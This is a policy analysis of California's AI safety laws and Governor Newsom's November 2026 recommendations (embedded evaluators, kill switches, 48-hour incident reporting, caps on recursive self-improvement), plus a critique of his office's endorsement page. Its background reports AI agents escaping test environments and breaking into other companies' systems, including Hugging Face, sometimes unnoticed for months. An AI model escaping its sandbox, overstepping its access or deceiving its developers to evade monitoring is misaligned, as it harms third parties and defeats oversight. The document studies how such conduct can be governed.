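# Reactions to Governor Newsom's AI safety framework collected by his office in November 2026

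## How California came to write new AI safety recommendations, 2024 to September 2026

On November 18, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for stronger state rules on the most advanced AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency had prepared the report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", which proposes placing outside assessors inside AI companies and giving the state power to order a dangerous model shut down. The next day, the governor's office published a collection of praise for the plan under the heading "Leaders from across the country celebrate Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI framework". The plan drew on ideas that Californian politicians and AI companies had argued over for more than two years, some of which came from a bill that Newsom had vetoed.

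California's rules matter outside the state because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies have their headquarters there, by the count Newsom uses. Congress had set no comparable rules.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which went to Newsom for his signature in September 2024. It covered AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, along with expensive modified versions of those models.

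AGORA's archived text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required that, before training a model, a developer be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. That meant stopping the training run, the model itself and every derivative of it under the developer's control. The developer also had to write down in advance the conditions under which it would do so, and to weigh the risk that a sudden stop would disrupt critical infrastructure. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download and run a copy. Because the definition covered only what was under the developer's control, SB 1047 did not require those companies to be able to switch off other people's copies.

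From January 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with all its duties, including shutdown capability, and publish a redacted copy of the findings. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. For the most serious violations, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the detailed regulations.

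Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His main objection, in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), was that the bill selected models only by size and cost. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, more specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. The bill also did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so would have applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading. He agreed with Wiener that rules were needed, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

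Newsom did not object specifically to the shutdown requirement or to outside audits in the message, so their return in 2026 is less of a contradiction than it looks. It is still a reversal, because he declined to enact either and did not take them up again for two years.

### The expert report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that his administration had enlisted leading figures in the field to help the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Three of them led the work: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025),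 came out on June 17, 2025, and set out eight principles for lawmakers under the motto "trust but verify".

The experts took no position on any bill, but they answered some of the questions the veto had left open. Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, and Bommasani and colleagues counted modeling, simulation and adversarial testing as such evidence, along with harms that have already happened. A state that follows this advice does not have to wait for an accident before it legislates. They described thresholds such as computing power as often imperfect but necessary, and advised the state to keep updating them. They also recommended protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbors for outside evaluators, and a system for reporting adverse events like those in other industries.

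Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after the veto. Cuéllar, Li and Chayes welcomed it as a move toward their report's principles, in a joint comment printed in the Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

The November report proposes to strengthen SB 53, which took effect in 2026, so the law's exact definitions matter. They come from the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

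A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The law keeps the computing threshold that Newsom had criticized in SB 1047, which he vetoed, but drops that bill's cost test. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

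A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or evade the control of its developer or user.

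Large frontier developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, secure unreleased model weights and would respond to an incident. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish and explain any material change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. This matters because the public may never hear of a model that a company uses only internally.

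All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law against a large frontier developer, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million, and far less than SB 1047 would have allowed for the worst violations.

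The law has two larger gaps. First, it sets no minimum safety and security standards that every company must meet. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can punish it for breaking its commitments but has little say over how demanding they are. Second, the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check its filings. A company must describe how it uses third parties to assess its risks, but it doesn't have to hire any. An earlier version of the bill would have required audits starting in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee.

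SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. The Office of Emergency Services may let companies meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal rule that is at least as strict.

### Two laws about auditors

Before the state could require outside checks, it needed a way to tell whether a checker was competent and independent. Newsom signed two bills on this in September 2026.

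Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO is an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated as having shown expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the application requirements, the criteria for choosing IVOs, and the procedures for suspending them. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and the company cannot control the IVO. Financial auditors work under a similar arrangement, and in both cases the worry is that a paying client can take its business elsewhere.

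Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) applies to AI auditors in general. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit in California without registering. A covered audit is roughly one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, or take on an audit where they have a financial interest that would compromise them. The public can report misconduct through the registry.

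Neither law requires companies to hire these auditors. Under SB 813, no company has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or run an AI system in the state. A company that volunteers for an audit gains a modest benefit. If someone later sues over harm from its system, the audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

### Executive Order N-9-26

By then, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their testing environments and attacked other companies' systems, in some cases without anyone noticing for months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and several other industry leaders endorsed the call. President Trump dismissed such calls as a "conspiracy", according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026), an article from the nonprofit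 newsroom CalMatters. By acting, Newsom, a likely presidential contender in 2028, could respond to the attacks and also oppose Trump.

On September 18, 2026, nine days after SB 813 became law, he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. An executive order binds the governor's own agencies. It cannot put new duties on private companies, which takes a statute, and so the core of this one is a request for advice. Newsom told the Government Operations Agency to consult the Office of Emergency Services and national experts, and to report by November 16 on whether certain changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work. He listed four that it had to cover:

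- requiring every large frontier developer to embed IVOs onsite in its labs, where they would carry out periodic audits and evaluations;
- requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already have to file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO verifying on an ongoing basis that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to take in a range of loss-of-control incidents, including the recent ones.

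The first item goes beyond anything in SB 1047, which would have required annual audits. An outside assessor stationed inside a company, often called an embedded evaluator, could in principle see a model while the company is still building it. The second item would fill the gap left when SB 53 lost its audit requirement. But its wording would let the auditor, an IVO, decide which standards are adequate for the verification, rather than leaving that decision to the state.

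The kill switch is what SB 1047 called a full shutdown, with continuous checking added. Newsom did not specify who could order its use. His order asks only for the switch, which could be left to the company alone to use, and not for an emergency shutdown authority, which would let the state order a dangerous model shut down.

The existing definition of a critical safety incident shows why he included the fourth item. SB 53 recognizes four kinds. Two of them, unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of harming more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model using deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially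 increased catastrophic risk. If an agent escapes a test environment and breaks into another firm's servers, but nobody gets hurt, the developer may have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state unless the episode fits the clause on deception, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. SB 1047 had a looser definition that did not require an injury. It covered a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

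The order also set earlier deadlines for carrying out the two laws Newsom had just signed. The agency must now finish the criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813, and set up the registry of auditors by December 1, 2027, thirteen months before the deadline in AB 1405. The earlier deadlines make sense because three of the four proposals depend on IVOs, and California did not yet have rules for designating any.

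The day before he signed the order, Newsom raised the possibility of calling a special session of the legislature. Kuang noted that recommendations delivered by November could supply material for that session.

On September 23, Newsom named four outside advisers in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026). Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who works on legal and regulatory design for AI, had reviewed a draft of the 2025 expert report. Rob Reich of Stanford had advised the federal government's AI Safety Institute. Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study had been acting director of the White House science office. Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter, had been the first White House chief digital officer. They had less than eight weeks to do the job. The announcement included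 a welcoming statement from each adviser. Goldman's was the most specific about the difficulty of the job, counting who verifies a lab's safety claims and whether anyone can reliably shut a model down among "the hardest questions in AI safety governance".

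## What the November 18 recommendations would do

The proposals in the November report are recommendations from a state agency, and AI companies will have no new duties unless the Legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it. If lawmakers adopted all of them, California would set minimum safety standards for AI companies, require outside assessors to test models from training onward, and receive reports of most serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model and limit how far companies let AI systems design their own successors.

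The Government Operations Agency, under its secretary, Nick Maduros, developed the report. It consulted the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and the four outside experts whom Newsom had named in September: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the announcement released with the report, describes these roles. Officially, the four experts only advised, though some journalists credited them with drawing up the recommendations.

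At least two of them, Reich and Nelson, defended the result in public. Reich complained that there is "more oversight of the cafeteria offering sandwiches to employees" at a frontier developer than of the models it designs. Nelson accused Big Tech of being cavalier about risk. Both comments appear in Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

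The governor's announcement condenses the proposals into three points. Khari Johnson of CalMatters compiled a longer list, reprinted in Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). In both lists, the agency went further than Newsom had asked. His executive order listed four changes to examine, which did not include state-set standards or a limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI). The agency also recommended letting the state order a shutdown, a question the order had left open.

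### Minimum standards, and who would have to meet them

Under SB 53, each large frontier developer writes its own safety rules, and the state can punish it for breaking them. One company could promise to test every new model for its ability to help build a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that fails. A competitor could promise only to consider such tests where appropriate. Both would comply with this part of the law as long as they did what they promised. The more careful company would run the greater legal risk because its promise is easier to break.

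The agency wants the state, rather than each company, to set the baseline. According to Lost Coast Outpost, the standards would cover safety, security and transparency, and would refer to national and international standards. If they included tests for biological weapons, even a careless company would have to run them, whatever its own framework promised.

Referring to outside standards would save state officials from writing technical rules from scratch in a field that changes every few months. It would also make companies less likely to face conflicting rules in California and elsewhere. But California's minimum requirements would depend partly on bodies the state does not control, which may move slowly or settle for less than the state wants.

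The plan would also narrow the job of auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Newsom's order had raised the possibility of letting an IVO decide which standards were adequate when it checked a company's filings, which would have given companies a reason to look for the IVO with the easiest standards. If the state sets the minimum, the IVO only has to judge whether the company meets it.

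The announcement's summary says only that "the state" would write the standards. The Legislature could put them in a statute, which is hard to revise, or assign them to an agency, which could revise its rules more easily but would gain considerable power over the industry. SB 1047 would have created a new board for similar work.

It is less clear which companies the standards would cover. The Governor of California describes them as "baseline standards for all AI developers", but most of SB 53's heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers. For example, a start-up with revenue of $400 million, too little to count as large, would be a frontier developer under current law if it trained a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It would have to report critical safety incidents but not write a frontier AI framework. Standards for all developers would also apply to it.

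Taken literally, the phrase also covers a five-person firm that trains a small model to sort invoices, though the plan probably isn't meant to send auditors to such firms. Other parts of the plan are narrower. For instance, developers of what Lost Coast Outpost calls "large AI systems" would have to demonstrate a working shutdown. A bill would need a definition, and Newsom's 2024 veto message makes one harder to write because he objected both to selecting models by size and cost alone and to strict rules for basic uses. A rule that satisfied both objections would have to be based on what a model can do and where people use it, which is harder to measure than revenue or computing power.

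### Testing from training to deployment

Companies would have to undergo independent safety testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. SB 53 and SB 813 leave outside testing voluntary, so the Legislature would have to make it compulsory before the voluntary system has started.

The early stages matter because a model can do damage before its developer releases it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot". An audit that began at release would have come too late. An evaluator working inside the lab could have examined the test environment beforehand, but might not have found the weakness.

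*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the proposed assessors "independent lab monitors". These monitors match the embedded evaluators in Newsom's order.

Compulsory testing guarantees auditors work but does not make them independent. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" because they want the labs to keep working with them, Lost Coast Outpost reported. SB 813's ban on payment by results does not remove that pressure, since an auditor may still want next year's contract.

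The agency recommends that the state license IVOs and revoke the license of any that loses its independence or technical expertise. It also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to IVOs itself, so that companies no longer choose their own examiners. Revoking a license punishes an auditor after the state has noticed something wrong, and soft pressure from companies is hard to notice. Assignment would deal with that pressure much more directly, because a company could not take its business elsewhere after a harsh report.

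Assignment has practical drawbacks, which may be why the agency recommends only considering it. State officials would need to know which IVOs are competent at which kinds of tests. Embedded evaluators also need time to learn how a lab works, so moving them often would waste some of their knowledge.

Another recommendation would add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a public computing cluster planned under SB 53, which the California Assembly describes as meant to support AI research and safety testing. A surcharge on voluntary audits would be a bad idea because it would discourage companies from ordering them. Once audits are compulsory, the surcharge becomes a modest tax on AI development.

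All of this depends on IVOs that do not yet exist. The criteria for choosing them are due by May 1, 2027, and organizations can apply only after that. Even if the Legislature passed a bill in January, designated IVOs would be unlikely to start work inside the labs before mid-2027. Lawmakers who wanted an earlier start would have to let evaluators begin under interim rules.

### Reporting within two days

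In the clearest change, the agency would cut SB 53's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours in most cases. It would keep a 24-hour deadline for "imminent catastrophic risks", a phrase Newsweek quotes from the November report.

SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. The proposed rule would shorten that to 48 hours, or 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

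The new deadline is also shorter than the 72 hours in SB 1047. After two days, a company may know that one of its agents got into another firm's servers but not how it got in or what it copied. The first report would often be incomplete, so lawmakers would probably want to require a fuller one later.

The 24-hour rule needs careful wording. SB 53 already requires companies to report an imminent threat to even one person within 24 hours, but it uses "catastrophic" only for much larger harms. If a new bill used the word in that sense and replaced the existing rule, companies would have twice as long to report a threat to one person's life. The agency probably doesn't intend this, since Newsweek presents the 24-hour deadline as a continuation of existing law.

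The emergency shutdown authority also depends on quick reports, because officials who learn of a runaway model 15 days late have probably missed the emergency.

A shorter deadline cannot help with an incident that the company has not discovered, because the deadline runs from discovery. Some of this year's breakouts went unnoticed for months. Embedded evaluators might have shortened that delay, but a 48-hour rule alone would not have.

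SB 53 may not cover a breakout in which nobody gets hurt. The Governor of California lists expanded incident reporting among the recommendations. For breaches like the one at Hugging Face, this expansion would matter more than the deadline, because without it a company could decide that it had nothing to report.

Two days before the launch, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under existing law, alleging among other things that the company had withheld information from regulators. According to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), the suit rests mainly on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that courts have typically applied to harms from products such as firearms and opioids. Tess Vartanian, a legal fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told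 Rubio-Licht that both claims rest on "novel, untested legal arguments". OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If the law specifically required companies to report such breaches, the state would avoid at least part of this argument, because a court would mainly have to decide whether the company had reported on time.

The agency also wants to extend SB 53's protection for AI whistleblowers, which covers employees, to contractors and former employees, according to Lost Coast Outpost. This would give the state another way to learn of an incident when a company has failed to report it or has decided it doesn't have to.

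### From company containment to a state shutdown order

According to Newsweek, the agency envisions a multi-layered system of intervention, which would be more gradual than the shutdown proposal's popular name, "kill switch", suggests.

Under the recommendations, a developer would have to prepare a risk-containment protocol, a plan for limiting the damage from a model and shutting it down if necessary. Governor Newsom calls these protocols "verified", so writing one would not be enough. Developers of large AI systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut down a model in an emergency.

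According to Lost Coast Outpost, the state's own power would apply last, when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone awry.

Suppose an agent escapes from a test environment and starts breaking into other companies' servers. The developer notices, cuts the agent's network access and takes the model offline. It then has 48 hours to report the incident to the state, which has no reason to order a shutdown. But suppose the model also serves millions of paying customers, and the developer keeps it running while engineers look for a fix. State officials could then order the company to shut it down immediately if they thought the danger was serious enough.

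In a Newsweek interview, the lawyer Parag Amin compared a kill switch to the fire extinguishers businesses must keep. The comparison fits the company's part of the plan, but the state's part is more like a fire marshal's power to close a building over the owner's objections, so it needs much more legal detail.

The trigger is the hardest part to define. The announcement's summary requires only "an emergency". Hashim and colleagues describe orders "in the event of imminent catastrophe", while Johnson's account depends on the company refusing to act. If the rule required a refusal, the state would have to wait even when a company was cooperating fully but working too slowly to prevent a disaster. If an emergency were enough, officials could overrule a company that was already handling the problem well. The best rule would probably allow an order when catastrophe is imminent and the company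 cannot or will not stop it in time.

A statute would also have to specify who can give the order, what evidence is required and how long the order can last. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a judge reviews the order before it takes effect or only afterward. Prior review would protect companies better, but it could delay a shutdown until it was too late to help.

A company could ignore an order and treat the fine as a business expense. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and even the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer takes in more than that on an average day. Making the power effective would require much larger fines, a new violation for each day of delay, or a court that could enforce the order directly.

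As with SB 1047, an order to a developer would not stop other people from running a model whose weights have been published.

### The power to cap recursive self-improvement

Governor Newsom uses "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to mean an AI model designing its own replacement without human involvement. The fear is that each generation of AI would build a more capable one until people could no longer understand or control the process. The agency recommends that the state have the power to cap both the development and the use of RSI.

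This proposal responds to events in the weeks before the launch, when a report suggested that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's AI development and OpenAI then published similar but less alarming evidence. By the shortest estimates that Hashim and colleagues mention, RSI could arrive as early as the summer of 2027, about when the first IVOs could begin work if everything went to schedule.

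The effect of a cap depends on what the law counts as RSI. In one case, an engineer asks a model to fix an error in the code that trains the next model. In a second, a team lets AI agents run hundreds of experiments that people have chosen. In a third, an AI system chooses the research, runs the experiments and trains its successor without anyone's approval. Only the third fits the announcement's definition. Lost Coast Outpost describes the proposal more broadly, as government limits on the use of AI to design AI, which could cover all three. A law based on that description would affect everyday work in AI labs. But a company might escape the narrower definition by having an employee click "approve" once a week.

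The agency also recommends that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would let regulators measure how much of this work is going on and whether it is growing. The state could also use this measure as the basis for a cap. Hashim and colleagues mention a related idea of limiting the percentage of a company's computing power that goes to research and development. Under a 10 percent limit, a company with 100,000 AI chips could use 10,000 of them for research and development and would have to use the rest for something else, such as serving customers.

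Such a limit would be hard to verify, because the same chips can switch between answering customers' questions and running research agents, and the company decides how to label the work. An independent party would have to check the records, so this proposal also relies on the IVOs. More efficient research methods would weaken a fixed limit over time, because a company could make faster progress with the same number of chips.

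Under the announcement's wording, the state would gain the authority to cap RSI, but companies could carry on as before until it did. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI nevertheless described the report as including a ban on RSI, according to Newsroom America. A bill could include either a ban or a power to set a cap. A ban would take effect without any further decision, but lawmakers would have to define RSI correctly at the first attempt. A power to set a cap would let regulators adjust the limit as they learned more, but it would also let them do nothing, and companies would press them heavily not to act.

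### A template for Washington

Newsom released the recommendations in Washington, D.C. He told reporters that the plan was meant for California but was also "a template for how we should be doing it federally", as quoted by Rubio-Licht. According to Newsroom America, he called on Congress and President Trump to adopt the framework or use it as "a floor, not a ceiling".

California could lose most of what the agency recommends under a federal ceiling, which would override stricter state rules. A federal floor would set a national minimum and leave states free to demand more.

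In the announcement, Newsom accused Trump of leaving regulation to the companies and "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". That was unlikely to persuade Trump to sign, and it makes more sense as an appeal to Congress and to voters ahead of a likely presidential campaign.

Rubio-Licht points out that without a federal framework, a state's regulations apply only within its borders. California's rules can still affect people in other states, because so many leading AI companies have their headquarters in California that it can regulate much of the industry. If a company changes how it trains a model to comply with California's rules, customers in other states get the same model.

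Lawmakers can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, may well be the one who decides whether to sign them.

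## The governor's statement of November 19 and the people it quotes

Newsom's office published *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), a collection of praise, the day after the launch. Its headline refers to "leaders from across the country", and it consists of a two-paragraph introduction and a list of quotations, one of them from Becerra.

The office published the statement online at 4:32 p.m. Pacific time on Thursday, November 19. The website keeps its records in universal time, in which the statement went up at 12:32 a.m. on November 20, so copies of the page can show either date.

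The statement quotes at least seven people and organizations, but the total is uncertain because an archived copy breaks off during the seventh quotation. Newsroom America's summary, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), names nobody else, but it leaves out one of the seven, so it may omit others too. It lists Newsom as its source and appeared within the same minute as the statement, so it is a rewritten press release, not independent reporting.

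Most of the quotations are posts from the social network X. The number in each post's web address encodes when it was posted, so readers can work out when five of the seven commented.

| Quoted | Description in the statement | Origin of the comment | Time in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Shooster | Executive director, Citizen Safe AI | X post | Nov. 19, 11:23 a.m. |
| Jason Wolfe | None | X post | Nov. 18, 11:19 a.m. |
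| Charlie Bullock | Senior policy director, LawAI | X post | Nov. 18, 11:04 a.m. |
| AVERI | Nonprofit working on third-party AI audits | X post | Nov. 18, 12:39 p.m. |
| Andrew Freedman | None | Link to his X profile only | Unknown |
| Xavier Becerra | Governor-elect | Campaign mailing | Unknown |
| Thomas Woodside | Co-founder, Secure AI Project | X post | Nov. 18, 12:30 p.m. |

The governor's launch announcement went online at 8:16 a.m. on November 18. Unless they had seen the November report in advance, Bullock, Wolfe, Woodside and AVERI had less than four and a half hours to read it before they commented. Bullock mentions a "quick first read" in his post. People who know the subject well can judge the outline of a policy in that time, but they can't do much to estimate its cost or how a court would treat it.

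The office put Shooster's post first and the governor-elect sixth, although Shooster's is the latest of the five posts that show a time. His is also the most flattering, since he writes that Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" if the recommendations become law.

Press offices often publish collections like this and choose the comments for their praise, so readers can't use the statement to estimate how many experts liked the plan. However, the office linked to most of the original posts and kept some less flattering remarks, such as Bullock's admission that he had expected the kill switch proposal to be "kind of silly".

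### The contrast with Trump

The governor's office writes in the introduction, "As Trump leaves AI companies to police themselves, California is leading." The launch announcement had made the same contrast in harsher terms, and the contrast was already familiar. In April, Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) described Newsom as positioning himself as "the inverse of President Trump on AI".

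The contrast has a real basis, since California's Legislature has passed more bills to regulate AI than any other state's, as Khari Johnson of CalMatters reported. But the line leaves out the Trump administration's push for federal rules. In March, the White House published a framework for federal AI legislation, and according to Axios the administration wanted a national standard that would preempt nearly all state AI laws. Trump's position was closer to allowing only federal rules than to leaving companies alone for good, though without a federal law the practical result for companies was much the same.

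The governor himself makes the comparison. Shooster, Wolfe, Bullock, AVERI, Freedman and Becerra don't mention Trump in their comments, and Freedman asks the federal government to adopt the same kind of oversight as the states. They endorsed a set of policies, but readers who skim the statement could easily think they had all taken Newsom's side in a party fight.

### Who the "leaders" are

None of the seven held public office on November 19. Becerra was still governor-elect, five are organizations that work on AI policy or people who belong to one, and Wolfe appears to be an AI researcher.

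"Leaders" is a fair word for some of them, since Shooster runs an organization and Freedman and Woodside each co-founded one. "From across the country" is harder to defend. The office doesn't give anyone's location, so the phrase may be true of where they live, but the only politician on the list is a Californian. A more accurate headline would have been that several AI policy specialists and California's next governor welcomed the plan.

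Newsom had gone to Washington to promote the plan as a blueprint for state legislation, according to CalMatters. Support from officials in other states would have been some evidence that their legislatures might copy it. The policy specialists' support shows that people who follow the subject closely think the ideas are sound, which is useful to legislators in Sacramento but is little evidence of the plan's political prospects in other states.

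Becerra's comment carries more weight than the rest because he can act on it. He was California's attorney general from 2017 to 2021, running the office that now enforces SB 53 against the largest AI companies, and then served as President Biden's health secretary. His interest in the plan is political, since he inherits the state's AI policy and will want some of the credit for it. According to his comment, Newsom's panel has provided "a starting point that I will build on", and California does not yet have the strongest frontier AI law in the country. The second point is a mild criticism of a law Newsom signed, though the page celebrates Newsom.

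The text comes from Becerra's campaign mailing list, so he wrote it for supporters. It is still a public commitment to seek legislation, which none of the other six can make.

### The groups behind the earlier laws

Several of the endorsers had been working toward similar policies long before the November report. Their approval was therefore predictable, which makes it weak evidence that the plan would persuade someone who started out neutral. Their praise may still be right. They probably work on these policies because they believe in them, and they know the details better than most people. None of these groups would have to pay for the audits or shut down a product, so they have less reason than an AI company to look for excessive costs.

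Thomas Woodside's organization, the Secure AI Project, is a nonprofit that develops and promotes AI safety legislation. It was one of three sponsors of SB 53, along with the advocacy groups Encode and Economic Security Action California. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that proposes or champions it, while the legislator who carries it is its author. Sponsors often help draft the bill and gather support for it.

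Woodside therefore has an interest in seeing the state build on SB 53 instead of replacing it. He also admits that the law has gaps, since he praises a fix to the scope of existing state laws. An advocate mainly protecting his own record would have been more likely to defend SB 53 as it stood. According to Newsroom America, he also called on Newsom and the Legislature to act now.

The statement gives no title for Andrew Freedman, and only his X handle, @AndrewFATHOM, hints at his job. He is a co-founder of Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted IVOs as a way to regulate AI and supported SB 813, the law that creates them. The November report would change IVOs from a voluntary service into a compulsory part of AI development, which is about as much as Fathom could have hoped for. Freedman calls the report "a full-throated endorsement of IVOs", and readers who don't know about Fathom would take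 this as an outsider's opinion. The governor's office should have named his organization, as it did for Shooster, Bullock and Woodside.

Fathom has also supported broader causes. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, lists Fathom as a backer alongside labor unions, religious groups and organizations that want to pause AI development. This support makes it unlikely that Fathom is simply trying to create business for auditors. Still, an organization can become attached to its own solution, and Fathom would have more trouble than a group with no history on the question accepting a finding that state inspectors would do the job better than private IVOs.

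In the same comment, Freedman congratulates Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised the state on the report. Hadfield has argued for years that governments should license private organizations to handle some AI regulation. IVOs, which Freedman also supports, are a version of that idea, and they now appear in a state document.

### AVERI and its ties

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, launched in January 2026 to push for outside audits of the companies that build frontier models. Its founder, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI for seven years as a policy researcher and adviser before leaving in October 2024. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) quotes his complaint that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" because nobody forces them to work with outside experts. The agency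 makes the same complaint about SB 53. Brundage discussed that law's weaknesses on a podcast in April, seven months before the report (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*).

AVERI wants audits to be compulsory but doesn't plan to sell them. Brundage told Kahn that it is a think tank and is not looking for corporate customers. In his announcement, *The Launch of AVERI*, he added that it would run some pilot audits with companies to show how audits could work.

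AVERI's main stake is in helping to decide what counts as a good audit, and it has already done a lot of that work. When it launched, Brundage and more than 30 other researchers published a proposal for four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 resembles the testing that companies already buy, in which outsiders examine a model with limited access. Level 4 would be rigorous enough for countries to rely on in a treaty. AVERI also co-founded the AI Evaluator Forum, and its staff helped write the forum's first standard. Brundage considers that standard a "bronze" one and wants a more detailed "gold standard" to follow.

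The Government Operations Agency still has to write its criteria for IVOs, and few organizations besides AVERI have a detailed proposal ready. AVERI could therefore have considerable influence on the criteria, especially if audits become compulsory and they decide who may enter an AI lab. Dozens of countries also want mandatory AI audits, according to Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

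By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years. Some of its donors have a more direct interest. One is the AI Underwriting Company, a specialized insurer. Brundage told Kahn that the insurer values audits as a way to check compliance with the standards it is writing. Compulsory audits would give such an insurer better information about the companies it covers, much of it at someone else's expense.

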